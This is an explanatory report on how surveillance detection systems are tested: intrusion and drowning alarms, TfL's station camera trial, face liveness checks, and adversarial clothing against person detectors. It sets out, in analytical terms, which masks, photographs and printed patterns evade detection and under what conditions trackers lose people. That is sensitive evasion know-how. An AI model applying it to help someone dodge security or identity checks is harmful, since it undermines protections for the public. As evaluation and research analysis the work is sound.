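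The definitions are strict. A bag counts as abandoned if it is still in the area after its owner has been gone for more than 60 seconds. In the sterile zone, the presence of any person counts as an "attack".

The index to the sterile-zone footage resembles the test matrix above. It lists nine ways of moving, including a crouching run, a log roll, dragging the body along the ground and walking with a ladder. One or two people approach the fence, either straight or diagonally, at one of four times of day and in front of one of two cameras, which makes 288 combinations. The index also lists 12 possible causes of false alarms, among them rabbits, foxes, bats, insects on the camera, shadows through the fence, and the camera switching from colour to black and white. Pairing each combination with each possible cause of a false alarm gives 3,456 cases. Each set of footage lasts about 24 hours, so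 it can hold only a sample of these cases, since including them all would mean one every 25 seconds.

The log rolls and body drags imitate intruders trying not to look like people. But the Home Office filmed these movements in advance, so actors couldn't find out that a particular product failed to detect log rolls and then use one every time. By the earlier distinction, the test uses imitation intruders but isn't adversarial.

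The footage came in three parts. Developers could obtain a training set to build their software and a test set to check it. The Home Office withheld the third set for the official evaluation. To be admitted, a supplier had to report a score of at least 0.7 on the public test set.

Withholding the third set protected well against memorised answers, but suppliers still knew the camera views and submitted a channel optimised for each one. The evaluation therefore tested new events at familiar places. A high score on the withheld footage is weaker evidence of how a system will perform at a customer's own fence, where the background and lighting are different.

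### How i-LIDS weighs misses against false alarms

In the evaluation, a product had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise the alarm. A later alarm counted as both a missed event and a false alarm. The Home Office ignored the first five minutes of each sequence, which gave the software time to adapt to the scene.

It then combined precision (p) with recall (r), the share of events that raised an alarm in time, in a score called F1:

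F1 = (α + 1) × r × p ÷ (r + α × p)

α is the "recall bias". At α = 1, recall and precision count equally. Below 1, precision counts for more, and as α grows large the score approaches recall alone. The Home Office set two values of α for each scene, depending on what the system was for. For the sterile zone, α was 0.65 if a guard had to respond to each alarm immediately, and 75 if the alarm only started a recording for someone to watch later.

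The choice can reverse the ranking of two products. Here are two invented ones:

| Product | Recall | Precision | F1 for live alerts (α = 0.65) | F1 for recording (α = 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| B | 75% | 95% | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The live role gives less weight to recall, even though a miss there lets an intruder through. This is probably because guards eventually stop responding if they are repeatedly sent out to false alarms set off by rabbits.

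A bigger problem is the base rate, because intrusions are far more common in acted footage than at a real fence. For example, a product that caught 190 of 200 acted attacks in 24 hours of film and raised 10 false alarms would have a precision of 95%. At a real fence with one intruder a year and the same 10 false alarms a day, guards would get about 3,650 false alarms a year, and precision would be about 0.03%. The number of false alarms per day is therefore more useful to a buyer than F1, although it also varies between sites because animals such as rabbits can set off alarms.

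The Home Office didn't publish the scores a product needed to pass. It listed successful products in a catalogue for government and operators of critical infrastructure, so outsiders could at best learn that a product had qualified. According to a notice on the page for its *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) user guide*, the Home Office stopped distributing the footage on 30 November 2014, while BRE, a British building research organisation, continued to offer sterile-zone evaluations.

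### A dummy on the bottom of the pool

ISO 20380, *Public swimming pools* (2017), is the international standard for drowning detection by camera. ISO reviewed it in 2023 and kept it in force. Under the standard, a system must detect a "stationary solid mass" lying on the bottom. ISO warns that these systems can't detect every drowning, such as one in which the person floats on or just below the surface. The test therefore covers only the last stage of some drownings.

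*Drowning Detection Systems* (2021), a study by the British fitness industry body ukactive, describes a test procedure that uses a dummy in place of a swimmer. The dummy is 65 to 100 cm long, weighs 4 to 10 kg and wears a woman's dark one-piece swimsuit. Testers divide the pool into a grid and lay the dummy in the middle of each square. The water is clear, the lighting is at least as bright as the supplier requested, and nobody is swimming.

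Each system has a fixed alarm time of at most 15 seconds after the dummy comes to rest. An alarm counts only if it sounds within 2 seconds of that time, early or late, and the system passes if this happens at at least 80% of the positions. In a test for false alarms, a swimmer stands still for 35 to 40 seconds at five places in the shallow part, and the system may raise the alarm at no more than two of them. In normal use, ISO allows an average of five false alarms per pool per day. At the pool imagined above, with one submersion in five years, that limit would permit about 9,000 false alarms for each real one.

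In 2019, ukactive tested four products, each in a different 25-metre pool. The manufacturers knew about the tests and understood that nobody would publish results for individual products. The testers also ran a shorter version of the tests with at least ten swimmers in the water, which ISO doesn't require.

| Alarm sounded | Empty pool (192 positions) | With swimmers (96 positions) |
|---|---|---|
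| Within 2 seconds of the set time | 46% | 36% |
| Within 15 seconds | 70% | 41% |
| Within 30 seconds | 84% | 81% |

The best of the four systems reached only 60% within the two-second margin in an empty pool, so none met the 80% requirement. This is less serious than it looks, because 51 of the 72 alarms that sounded within 30 seconds but missed the margin came two to five seconds early, which does a drowning person no harm. The testers also had to judge by eye when the dummy had stopped moving, and a small error in that judgment could turn a pass into a failure.

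The 31 positions where no alarm came within 30 seconds are harder to excuse. One system detected the dummy at every position, while the worst missed it at 38% of positions.

The swimmers seem to have delayed the alarms more than they prevented them. The share of positions with an alarm within 30 seconds hardly changed, but the share within 15 seconds dropped by 29 percentage points. If the positions were independent, chance alone would account for a difference of about 12 points. They aren't independent, since they all come from the same four pools. The method also changed, because the first test used a rope to place the dummy and the second used an assistant in the water. Still, the drop is large enough to take seriously, and the 15-second limit matters most to someone who is drowning. The products may have improved since 2019, but the official test still takes place in a pool without swimmers.

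A German guideline of June 2019 fills part of this gap. As ukactive describes it, testers use either an adult or a dummy with movable limbs, under conditions as close as possible to ordinary use, and the detection rate must reach 90%. The swimsuit should stand out as little as possible from the floor or wall; a dark one on white tiles would be about the easiest target to detect. The guideline gives the software longer to raise the alarm, on the grounds that a busy pool demands more computing.

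ISO 20380 also calls for a quick test every day and a full test every six months. These tests should by now have produced thousands of results from ordinary pools. ukactive planned to analyse the results but dropped the idea because it found so few on record.

### Acting out the struggle

An alarm that waits for a body on the bottom comes late. ISO is therefore drafting a second standard, ISO 20288, for systems that recognise trouble earlier. The draft, ISO's *Public Swimming Pools* (2026), dated December 2025, defines three behaviours:

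- *Submersion with struggle:* the swimmer's head goes under at least three times, for at least 20 seconds in total, over the course of 45 seconds. The swimmer moves less than 2 metres horizontally.
- *Submersion without struggle:* the swimmer goes under and stays there for 30 seconds.
- *Inactive at the surface:* the swimmer floats face down without moving for 45 seconds.

A lifeguard or rescue diver can play the casualty, or testers can pull a mannequin under with a rope. Testers divide the pool into 4-by-4-metre squares and test every square, but only one behaviour in each. A system might therefore pass even if it misses all face-down swimmers in one corner, because the tester acted out a struggle there instead.

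To pass, a system must detect at least 80% of the events overall and 60% for each behaviour. The sample report form has 24 squares for a pool of 25 by 15 metres, which gives 8 trials per behaviour if the tester follows ISO's advice to divide them equally. Five detections out of 8 meet the 60% requirement. A system that detects only half of all struggling swimmers would, by chance, score at least five about 36% of the time. The draft also lets a tester try a behaviour only once, in which case a single detection counts as 100%.

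The permitted number of false alarms rises to 15 a day per pool, three times the limit in ISO 20380. Earlier warnings seem to require this higher limit, since many children go underwater three times in 45 seconds while playing.

The definitions are so exact that a supplier could program them into the software. The software would then pass by timing the actor's dips, but might miss a real swimmer who drifted three metres while struggling. ISO acknowledges that the test can't include all the ways drowning people behave. An annex describes other forms of struggle, such as beating the water sideways with the arms or moving the hands and legs as if climbing a ladder. Those descriptions are for information only, and some details of the required tests are still open, including who or what should play the struggling swimmer.

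### Raised arms at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's Underground, combined acted and real events in a different way. Working with the telecoms company Virgin Media O2, it connected software to existing cameras at Willesden Green station to alert staff to what passengers were doing. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*, which relies on reporting by *WIRED*, says the trial ran from October 2022 to September 2023 and used 11 algorithms, including one that searched for weapons.

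TfL needed no actors for some events, such as fare dodging, which happens every day. Staff could train the software by marking examples in several hours of ordinary footage. Aggression was harder to train for. According to an article quoted in *AI CCTV analysis at Willesden Green*, a discussion on a railway forum, TfL trained the system to look for people with both arms raised, a posture TfL thought was common in aggressive incidents.

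A gesture like this is convenient to test because staff can safely perform it a hundred times, and anyone watching the video can agree whether it happened. But it is only a proxy for an assault. Suppose the software detects 90% of raised arms, and 40% of real assaults include the gesture. The software would then catch about 36% of assaults by detecting the gesture, but staff could not learn the 40% figure by rehearsing it. The software may also raise an alert when someone stretches or waves to a friend.

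The trial produced more than 44,000 alerts, over 26,000 of them for fare evasion. The system sent 19,000 of the alerts to station staff in real time, more than 50 a day. These figures don't measure how often the system was wrong. Checking a random sample of about 400 alerts would give the share that were correct to within 5 percentage points, but finding the events it missed would mean watching footage that produced no alerts.

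Briefly's *Why AI surveillance cameras keep getting it wrong*, another summary of the *WIRED* article, reports that children who followed their parents through the ticket barriers set off fare-evasion alerts, and that the software had trouble telling folding bikes from ordinary ones. TfL later reconfigured the system to stop counting children as fare dodgers. A scriptwriter might well have forgotten both the children and the folding bikes, but they turned up in a real station without any planning. A good trial needs both acted events, which are the practical way to test for rare emergencies, and ordinary passengers, who are the better source of distractors.

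### How closely acting resembles the real thing

Acting can make a test too hard, too easy, or too hard in some ways and too easy in others. The dummy in ISO 20380 is about the size of a toddler, which should make it harder to find than an adult, but its dark swimsuit makes it easier to see against pale tiles. The dummy's measurements don't show which effect is larger, and this probably differs from pool to pool.

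Human actors also vary less than real casualties. ISO's draft asks them to perform in a "correct, uniform and repeatable manner", because two products can only be compared fairly if they face the same events. Eight struggles acted by the same lifeguard provide less evidence than eight independent trials, as with repeated walks by one volunteer. The draft recommends using different people and taking account of their sex, age and ethnicity, which helps, but they are all still trained swimmers who know they are safe.

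Bystanders also behave differently in tests than in real emergencies. In ukactive's tests, the swimmers knew about the dummy and carried on with their lengths. In a real emergency, they might crowd round and block the camera's view, or notice the casualty before the software detects a problem.

Testers could measure the effect of acting directly by collecting recordings of real emergencies, staging each one again in the same place and light, and running the software on both versions. Any difference in the detection rate would come mostly from the acting. Recordings of real cases also help to improve the scripts. ISO's draft lists in its references a pilot study by Carballo-Fazanes, Bierens and colleagues on how drowning people visibly behave, and testers could compare the lifeguards' performances with such findings.

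Reports of rescues are a poor substitute for staged tests. ukactive says manufacturers claim their systems have detected and prevented 30 drowning incidents, but notes that lifeguards might have noticed some of those swimmers anyway. Nobody has an equally careful count of the times a system failed to raise an alarm.

Pools could produce that count together. If 200 pools saved the video every time a lifeguard pulled someone out, whether or not the alarm had sounded, and each had one such case in five years, they would collect about 40 a year. They would reach 60 in 18 months, while a single pool would need 300 years. According to ukactive, the obstacle is that pool operators have no standard way of reporting incidents and no agreed definition of an incident.

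## Standard tests with photographs, masks and disguises

Testers of face recognition at border gates, airport kiosks and online identity checks often try to fool the system. They hold a photograph up to the camera, play a video on a screen or put on a mask, and count how often the system treats the image or mask as an ordinary face. By contrast, actors who climb a fence or sink in a pool to test an alarm usually aren't trying to avoid detection.

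An attempt to fool a face recognition system with a photograph, mask or disguise is called a presentation attack. Presentation attack detection (PAD), which companies often sell as "liveness detection", is the part of the system that checks whether a real, undisguised face is in front of the camera. Active PAD requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while passive PAD only analyses the images. Some devices also use hardware such as near-infrared lights.

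### Passing for someone else and going unrecognised

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the standard usually cited as ISO/IEC 30107-3, measures the success of impostors and concealers separately. An impostor wants the system to match their face with another person's photograph, as when someone uses a stolen passport at a border gate. A concealer, such as a person on a watchlist, wants to avoid a match.

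A concealer only has to stop looking like themselves, which is usually easier than looking like one particular person, as an impostor must. Suppose that a mask gets past PAD on 20% of attempts, and that the matching software then matches the wearer to the passport's owner 30% of the time. The impostor succeeds on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of attempts. If the mask also stops the software from recognising the wearer's own face 95% of the time, a concealer succeeds on 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of attempts against a watchlist check with the same PAD. Without PAD, as in the LFR chain described earlier, the concealer succeeds on 95%.

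For gates, ISO/IEC defines the impostor attack presentation accept rate, the share of impostor attempts that the whole system accepts. For watchlists, it defines the concealer attack presentation non-identification rate, the share of attempts in which the system fails to return the concealer's own record. A police force would need the watchlist measure to know how well its LFR identifies people in disguise. The American tests described below don't report it, and those that involve deception measure only how often PAD detects the attack.

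### Error rates for attacks and for honest users

The standard sorts attack objects into "species". All the objects in a species come from the same recipe but can show different people, so photographs of 20 faces printed in the same way are one species, and silicone masks made by one method are another. PAD then has two error rates:

- Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks of one species that PAD accepts as genuine ÷ all attacks of that species
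- Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = honest presentations that PAD flags as attacks ÷ all honest presentations

An honest presentation is any good-faith attempt, even a clumsy one. As in face matching, a stricter threshold lowers the APCER but raises the BPCER. The 2023 edition introduced a measure for gates that adds the share of impostor attacks accepted to the share of honest users rejected. A gate that rejected everyone would score 100%, even though it accepted no impostors.

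The APCER belongs to one species because an average over several can be badly misleading. Here are invented results for one kiosk:

| Attack object | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Photograph on a screen | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Paper mask | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Rigid mask | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Flexible mask | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

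An attacker who knows about the flexible mask gets through four times out of five, even though a brochure could truthfully claim that the kiosk stops 95% of attacks. The average also depends on how the tester divided the attempts among the objects. With 200 attempts for each object and the same five rates, about 17% of attacks would succeed rather than 5%.

For this reason, the standard has a separate measure for the most successful species within a given "attack potential", which covers the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. If the flexible mask in the table took expert work and the other objects took almost none, the kiosk's worst-case APCER would be 2% against low-effort attackers and 80% against experts. A buyer can then decide which attackers to worry about.

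ISO/IEC gives an example in which the system with the higher average detection rate can be less secure. Testers present each of 10 attack species 100 times. One system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other detects 85% of attacks from every species. The second system is safer if attackers can find out about the tenth species. If something prevents them from using that species, such as a guard who would notice it, the first system is better.

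Reporting each species separately also requires more attempts. By the rule of three, 100 independent attempts without an error give an upper bound of about 3% on the APCER. Establishing that bound for each of 10 species therefore takes 1,000 attempts, or more if testers reuse the same objects or wearers.

### NIST's test of 82 programs

NIST, the American standards institute, ran the largest of the public tests described here. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 programs that 45 developers submitted in January and February 2023. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion, NIST's word for avoiding recognition. The test covered only passive software running on stored images. NIST used about 20,000 images and videos of attacks and 21,000 of honest people, and most were stills. Everyone in them cooperated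 with a fixed colour camera, keeping a neutral expression and their face near the centre of the picture.

NIST used nine types of attack but named only the three that several developers detected well. It withheld the other six partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to them. The table shows the share of attacks that the best program missed when NIST set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of images that contained no attack.

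| Attack type | Looking for impersonation | Looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
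| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | 5.2% |

The best program differs from row to row, so no single product achieved all these results. In the evasion task, one program from the Korean developer Kakao Brain missed none of the type 5 attacks, but it missed 57% of the silicone masks and 82% of the type 4 attacks. Stricter thresholds would catch more attacks but also flag more images that contained no attack. The best program flagged 19% of such images when set to miss no more than 1% of the type 4 attacks in the same task.

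The evasion column looks worse partly because fewer programs entered, so there was less chance of a very good one. But one of the programs that did both tasks on the same pictures, from Cyberlink, missed 1% of the silicone masks when looking for impersonation and 60% when looking for evasion, so the number of entrants doesn't explain the whole difference. A good impersonation result is therefore weak evidence of how well the same product detects evasion.

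The tests with zoomed photographs show how much the software can depend on incidental clues. In the ordinary version of this attack, the image usually includes the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. Without those clues, the lowest miss rate for evasion rose from 0.9% to 6%. Ngan and colleagues write that errors rose for every program, but in their evasion tables one program's misses fell from 47% to 30%.

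A measured rate of zero does not rule out a small true rate. For the 207 images of silicone masks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.4%, and the limit is higher if the images show only a few different masks or wearers.

Many programs were better at detection with video than with a single still from the same session. Adding together the scores of four good programs gave better results than the best single program on every type of impersonation attack.

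These appear to be NIST's latest published figures for attack detection, although the programs are more than three years old. NIST's rules for new entries to its continuing face tests (NIST, 2016), on a page updated in April 2025, list several other tracks but not attack detection.

### Homeland Security's checkpoint rallies

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests complete systems with live volunteers at its Maryland Test Facility. Its Biometric Technology Rally has tested checkpoint equipment since 2018. In the first round, 364 volunteers of varied ages and backgrounds took part in 4,368 assessments, according to Biometric Update's *DHS ‘very pleased’ with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D*. They went through a mock security checkpoint, where each system had to capture and match their faces, and in some cases their irises too, within a realistic time limit.

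In the early rounds, volunteers went through one at a time. Biometric Update (2020) reported that DHS planned to test small groups that year, with people moving freely as they do at airports. In a test with groups of two to four, the best combination of camera and matching software identified more than 97% of people in under two seconds each, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Testing Shows Effectiveness Of Facial Capture, Recognition With Small Groups*. The 2021 round included people wearing protective face masks (Virginia Bio, 2021). About 600 people volunteered for another round, according to ExecutiveGov.

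These tests measure speed and performance under ordinary difficulties. The volunteers cooperated, and those in face masks represented travellers protecting their health. The 97% figure therefore does not measure resistance to deception, although walking through a checkpoint is closer to an LFR deployment than anything in NIST's test.

### Homeland Security's tests on phones

DHS tests deception in a different series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which a user photographs an identity document, takes a selfie and has to show that a live person is present. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the 2025 round took place entirely on consumer smartphones, and the selfie-matching part had 1,632 volunteers.

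The presentation attack detection (PAD) part covered six active and 12 passive systems. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for attack errors, errors on honest users and speed, and for user satisfaction with the active systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems and one of the 12 passive systems met at least the threshold for attack errors.

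The active systems were tested on real users in person, while the passive ones processed stored samples, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a company press release. The results therefore don't show that active PAD is better.

The passive system that met the threshold, from Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%, and took 2.3 seconds to process a sample. An active system from Idemia Public Security had an APCER of 3.3%, a BPCER of 4.8% and an average transaction time of 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but flagged about 6% of honest users, just over the 5% limit. This was presumably Identy.io's, since the company says its system was the only one that accepted no attacks. The company left the 6% figure out of its headline, which mentions only the result for attacks.

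A system that stops difficult attacks may still fail against easier ones. DHS sorted the attacks into classes A, B and C, with C the most difficult. Aware said its passive system, P2, blocked every class C attack, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. But only Paravision's passive system met the overall threshold for attack errors, so P2 must have let some easier attacks through.

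Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* describes DHS's own summary, from September 2026, of the 2025 results. The median PAD system let 96% of honest users through, but it detected only 53% of attempts with the attack object that worked best across the systems. The selfie-matching software did much better at telling faces apart, detecting 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts.

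The 2026 round had produced no PAD results by early October. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the round adds tests of AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes. DHS plans to hold tests about twice a year from now on. The deepfake results will matter most for remote checks, where the attacker controls the phone and may be able to replace the camera's video, which someone walking past a police camera normally can't do.

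### Why the results don't carry over to street cameras

The DHS phone results and NIST's results on posed pictures don't predict how often PAD would detect a disguised person in a crowd. A phone user holds the camera close, looks into it and can try again if the picture is poor. In the street, people pass the camera once, often at a distance and at an angle, and the system can't prompt them to blink.

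NIST counted an image that a program couldn't process as a detected attack. This is sensible at a gate, which stays shut until the system accepts someone. In the street, a person whose face the software can't process can keep walking, which is what someone hiding their identity wants. NIST's scoring therefore counts as a success an outcome that would be a miss in a police deployment.

False alarms would also be a problem. NIST's table is based on allowing 1% of honest images to be flagged. In a crowd of 50,000, that would be about 500 false alarms a day, compared with about 10 false alerts from face matching in the earlier example. The real number could be much higher, because NIST treated ordinary protective face masks as an evasion attack, and a program that detects all such masks would flag everyone who wears one because of a cold.

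Results from close-up tests probably apply to distant cameras more reliably when an attack succeeds than when it fails. If presentation attack detection (PAD) software misses a mask in a sharp close-up, it is unlikely to do better with the fewer pixels from a distant camera. If it detects the mask, it may be relying on detail that the distant camera can't capture.

### What a pass means

Many products take a pass-or-fail laboratory test before entering a comparison like the DHS rally. Paravision describes the tests by iBeta, a commercial laboratory, as a baseline and the rally as the "gold standard buying guide". Paravision did well in the rally, so it has an interest in promoting it, but the distinction is fair because a pass shows that a product met a minimum standard, not how much it differs from other products.

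A test result applies only to the attacks the tester tried, the effort they put in, and the version they tested. ISO/IEC warns that slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, and that another laboratory may not reproduce the error rates. A more skilled tester might succeed more often with the same kind of photograph, mask or disguise.

No list of attacks can be complete. For fingerprints, the standard estimates that testers could easily define tens of thousands of species from current materials, and that the results still wouldn't apply to a new material. Testers can sample an honest crowd more or less at random, but not attacks that nobody has invented yet.

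At an APCER of 3.3%, an attacker who can make 10 independent attempts has about a 29% chance (1 − 0.967¹⁰) of getting past PAD at least once. Limiting the number of attempts may therefore protect a kiosk as much as better software would.

Testers can make a fixed list of attacks more informative by keeping it secret. LivDet-Face, a university competition, runs entries on images that the developers haven't seen. Its best entry in 2024 had an average classification error rate of 4.93%, according to Biometric Update's *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark*, but an average can be low even if one type of attack usually works. Secrecy also makes the results less useful to buyers. A border agency can read in NIST's results that the best evasion detector missed 62% of type 4 attacks, but it can't tell whether its own officers would notice a type 4 attack at a glance.

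## Research attacks with printed patterns and clothing

Researchers have also tried to use printed patterns and special clothing to hide people's whole bodies from person detectors. A person detector is software that draws a box around each person in a picture and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many intrusion alarms, people counters and tracking systems depend on one. Live facial recognition looks for faces, so the results below don't apply to it directly.

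### Why a computed pattern can fool a detector

A detector learns from example pictures which edges, textures and shapes usually appear with people. It combines thousands of small clues, most of which a human viewer would never notice, into a score. Researchers use a computer to adjust an adversarial pattern until it lowers that score.

A very simplified detector might compute its score as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.02 in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 0.02, because the effects mostly cancel out. Choosing each direction so that every change lowers the score reduces it by 2, a hundred times as much. Real detectors aren't simple sums, and a printed pattern covers only part of the picture, but the example shows why a computed pattern can work much better than a random one that looks just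 as strange.

Printers shift colours, cloth folds, arms cover parts of the pattern, and cameras blur and compress the picture. If these changes distort a computer-designed pattern enough, it works no better than a random one.

Distance also reduces the detail a camera captures from a pattern. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a surveillance camera that records 1,920 pixels across a view 87.6° wide. At 20 metres that view is about 38 metres across, so a pattern half a metre wide covers about 25 pixels. If the software then shrinks the picture to 416 pixels across, the size the researchers used to compute their pattern, the pattern covers only five or six pixels.

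*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that a printed patch could hide people from one detector, but the patch worked poorly on detectors of a very different design. Researchers then put patches on clothing, but a camera may see only a bent piece of a single patch, as Wei, Tang and colleagues explain in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). Many later designs therefore cover most of the garment.

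### How researchers test the patterns

Recent studies differ greatly in how they test patterns on real people. Huang and colleagues filmed printed clothing from high-mounted cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested clothing on thermal cameras, which sense heat. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a printed patch 24 cm square. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes clothing made for both ordinary and thermal cameras, with a pattern the wearer can switch on.

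| Study | Setting of the physical test | Distance | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Camera 3 m up indoors, 5 m up outdoors | 5–30 m | Detector missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images |
| Zhu and colleagues | Eight volunteers turning on the spot, indoors and outdoors | 3, 5 or 7 m | Missed in 80% of images indoors, 77% outdoors |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 trials at each of nine positions | 0.5–1.5 m | Strongest at 1–1.5 m and from straight ahead |
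| Long and colleagues | Room, lift, shopping mall and street | Up to 30 m and beyond | Example pictures and videos |

Long and colleagues measured their success rates on stored images onto which they pasted the pattern. Such rates tend to be too high for real clothing. Huang and colleagues found a miss rate of about 90% on computer-generated images and 75% on real ones, with the same type of detector. Zhu and colleagues got 86% in simulation, 6 to 10 percentage points more than with volunteers.

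Zhu and colleagues had the same volunteers wear ordinary clothes, clothes with a randomly arranged pattern, and clothes with the computed pattern. They took 6,000 images from 100 videos, 2,000 for each kind of clothing. Indoors, the detector missed people in 7% of the images with ordinary clothes, 27% with the random pattern, and 80% with the computed pattern. About 19 points of the 73-point increase came from wearing any odd pattern, so comparing the computed pattern only with ordinary clothes would overstate the effect of the computation.

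The 2,000 images of the computed pattern show only eight people. If images of the same person have a correlation of 0.25, as in the earlier example of repeated walks, the 2,000 images give about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Neighbouring video frames are probably more alike than separate walks, so the real margin may be wider. Even so, the differences between the three kinds of clothing are too large to be due to chance.

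Huang and colleagues found that their clothing worked much better on people who stood still. The detector found the wearers in 9% of images when they stood, 29% when they swung their arms and 36% when they walked. It found everyone who wore ordinary clothes. Testing people who stand still would therefore overstate how well the clothing works on a pavement. In the thermal test, the miss rate for standing volunteers fell from 81% to 61% when they crossed their arms.

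Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but a camera mounted 5 metres up is always farther than that from a pedestrian's chest. They also tested only angles within 30° of straight ahead. They ran 20 trials per position, so even 20 successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

The thermal clothing lost much of its effect beyond 8 metres, and the visible-light pattern of Long and colleagues weakened beyond 30 metres. But in the test by Huang and colleagues, detectors generally did worse as the wearer moved away. These results can all be correct, because distance blurs the pattern but also leaves the detector fewer pixels of the person. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the camera and the detector.

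*Camera height.* A high camera sees the chest at a slant, with the head and shoulders covering part of it. Huang and colleagues recommend pointing cameras down at more than 45° to resist patterns on the torso. Their simulation gives little support for that figure, because the detector still missed nearly everyone at angles up to 60°. The miss rate fell to 57% only when the camera was almost overhead. A camera 5 metres up sees the ground at more than 60° only within about 3 metres of the point below it, so this protection would mean losing a lot of coverage.

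In a simulated clear night, the detector missed 31% of people in ordinary clothes and 79% of those in the most effective clothing, an increase of 48 or 49 percentage points. Long and colleagues instead measure the percentage fall in the number of people detected, which would be 70% here. A 79% miss rate in one study and a 70% fall in detections in another may therefore describe the same result.

The confidence threshold also affects how successful an attack appears. Huang and colleagues counted a person as missed if the score was 0.5 or lower, or if the box didn't fit the person closely enough. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 and found that a higher threshold made their clothing look more successful. An installed alarm with a lower threshold might still react to a score of 0.4 or a badly placed box.

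Yan and colleagues scored their stored-image tests against the detector's own output on the unaltered pictures, so the ground truth left out anyone the detector had missed in those pictures.

### Frames missed and people lost

Most of these rates are shares of images, but a guard needs to know whether the system loses track of the person. Systems that follow people use a tracker, which links the detections in successive frames into one path and allows for occasional misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common setup for driving cameras at 30 frames a second. The tracker starts a path after detections in 6 consecutive frames and drops it after 60 frames without one.

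Suppose someone in patterned clothing crosses the view in 10 seconds, or 300 frames, and the detector misses them in 225 of these. The miss rate is 75%, but what happens to the path depends on when the misses occur:

| Frames in which the detector finds the person | What the tracker does |
|---|---|
| Every fourth frame | Never starts a path |
| The first 75 frames, then none | Follows for about 4 seconds, then loses the person |
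| Five bursts of 15 frames, each followed by a gap of 45 | Follows until the end |

This assumes that the tracker links each new detection to the right person. If the tracker was already following the person before the pattern came into view, a detection in every fourth frame would be enough to continue the path. An alarm that needs only one detection would go off in all three cases. The same 75% could therefore mean that the system loses everyone or no one.

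If misses were independent, the chance of 60 in a row would be about 3 in 100 million at a miss rate of 75%, and about 30% at a miss rate of 98%. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack aimed only at the detector needs a success rate above 98% to erase an object from the tracker, which no attack they knew of had achieved. In practice, misses come in clusters, for example while the wearer faces the camera, so long gaps are more common than they would be if misses were independent.

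Huang and colleagues measured these gaps in a simulated street with a camera 4.5 metres up. With the detector they had used to compute the pattern, the longest gap in a sequence was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29. Gaps that short wouldn't make the tracker in the example drop a path, but frequent gaps could stop it from starting one.

They also tested four trackers. The failure rate ranged from 6% to 89%, compared with 5% to 15% for ordinary clothes. This rate appears to count frames, not people, so it doesn't show that 89% of wearers evaded tracking. For the two worst-performing trackers, the longest stretch in which the tracker lost the wearer rose from 10 frames to 74 and from 8 to 47. The average number of identity switches, in which the tracker treats the same person as somebody new, rose from 1 to about 2. A switch may not matter for an intrusion alarm, but in a cashierless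 shop it could break the link between a customer and their bill, as probably happened to the reporter who changed his jacket.

The tracker can also be a weakness. Jia and colleagues altered recorded driving video so that the detector put the box in slightly the wrong place, which sent the tracker in the wrong direction. This worked nearly every time if they fooled the detector in three consecutive frames, while attacks that only hid the object worked at most 25% of the time. The experiment shows that a tracker can fail even when the detector is wrong in very few frames, but it doesn't show that clothing could cause this in a street.

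Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, from results like these, that tests on single frames can't establish how robust a surveillance system is. Their review contains no new measurements, but the wide spread between the four trackers supports their argument. They make a similar point about systems that combine ordinary and thermal cameras, where a result for one camera may be weak evidence of how the pair performs.

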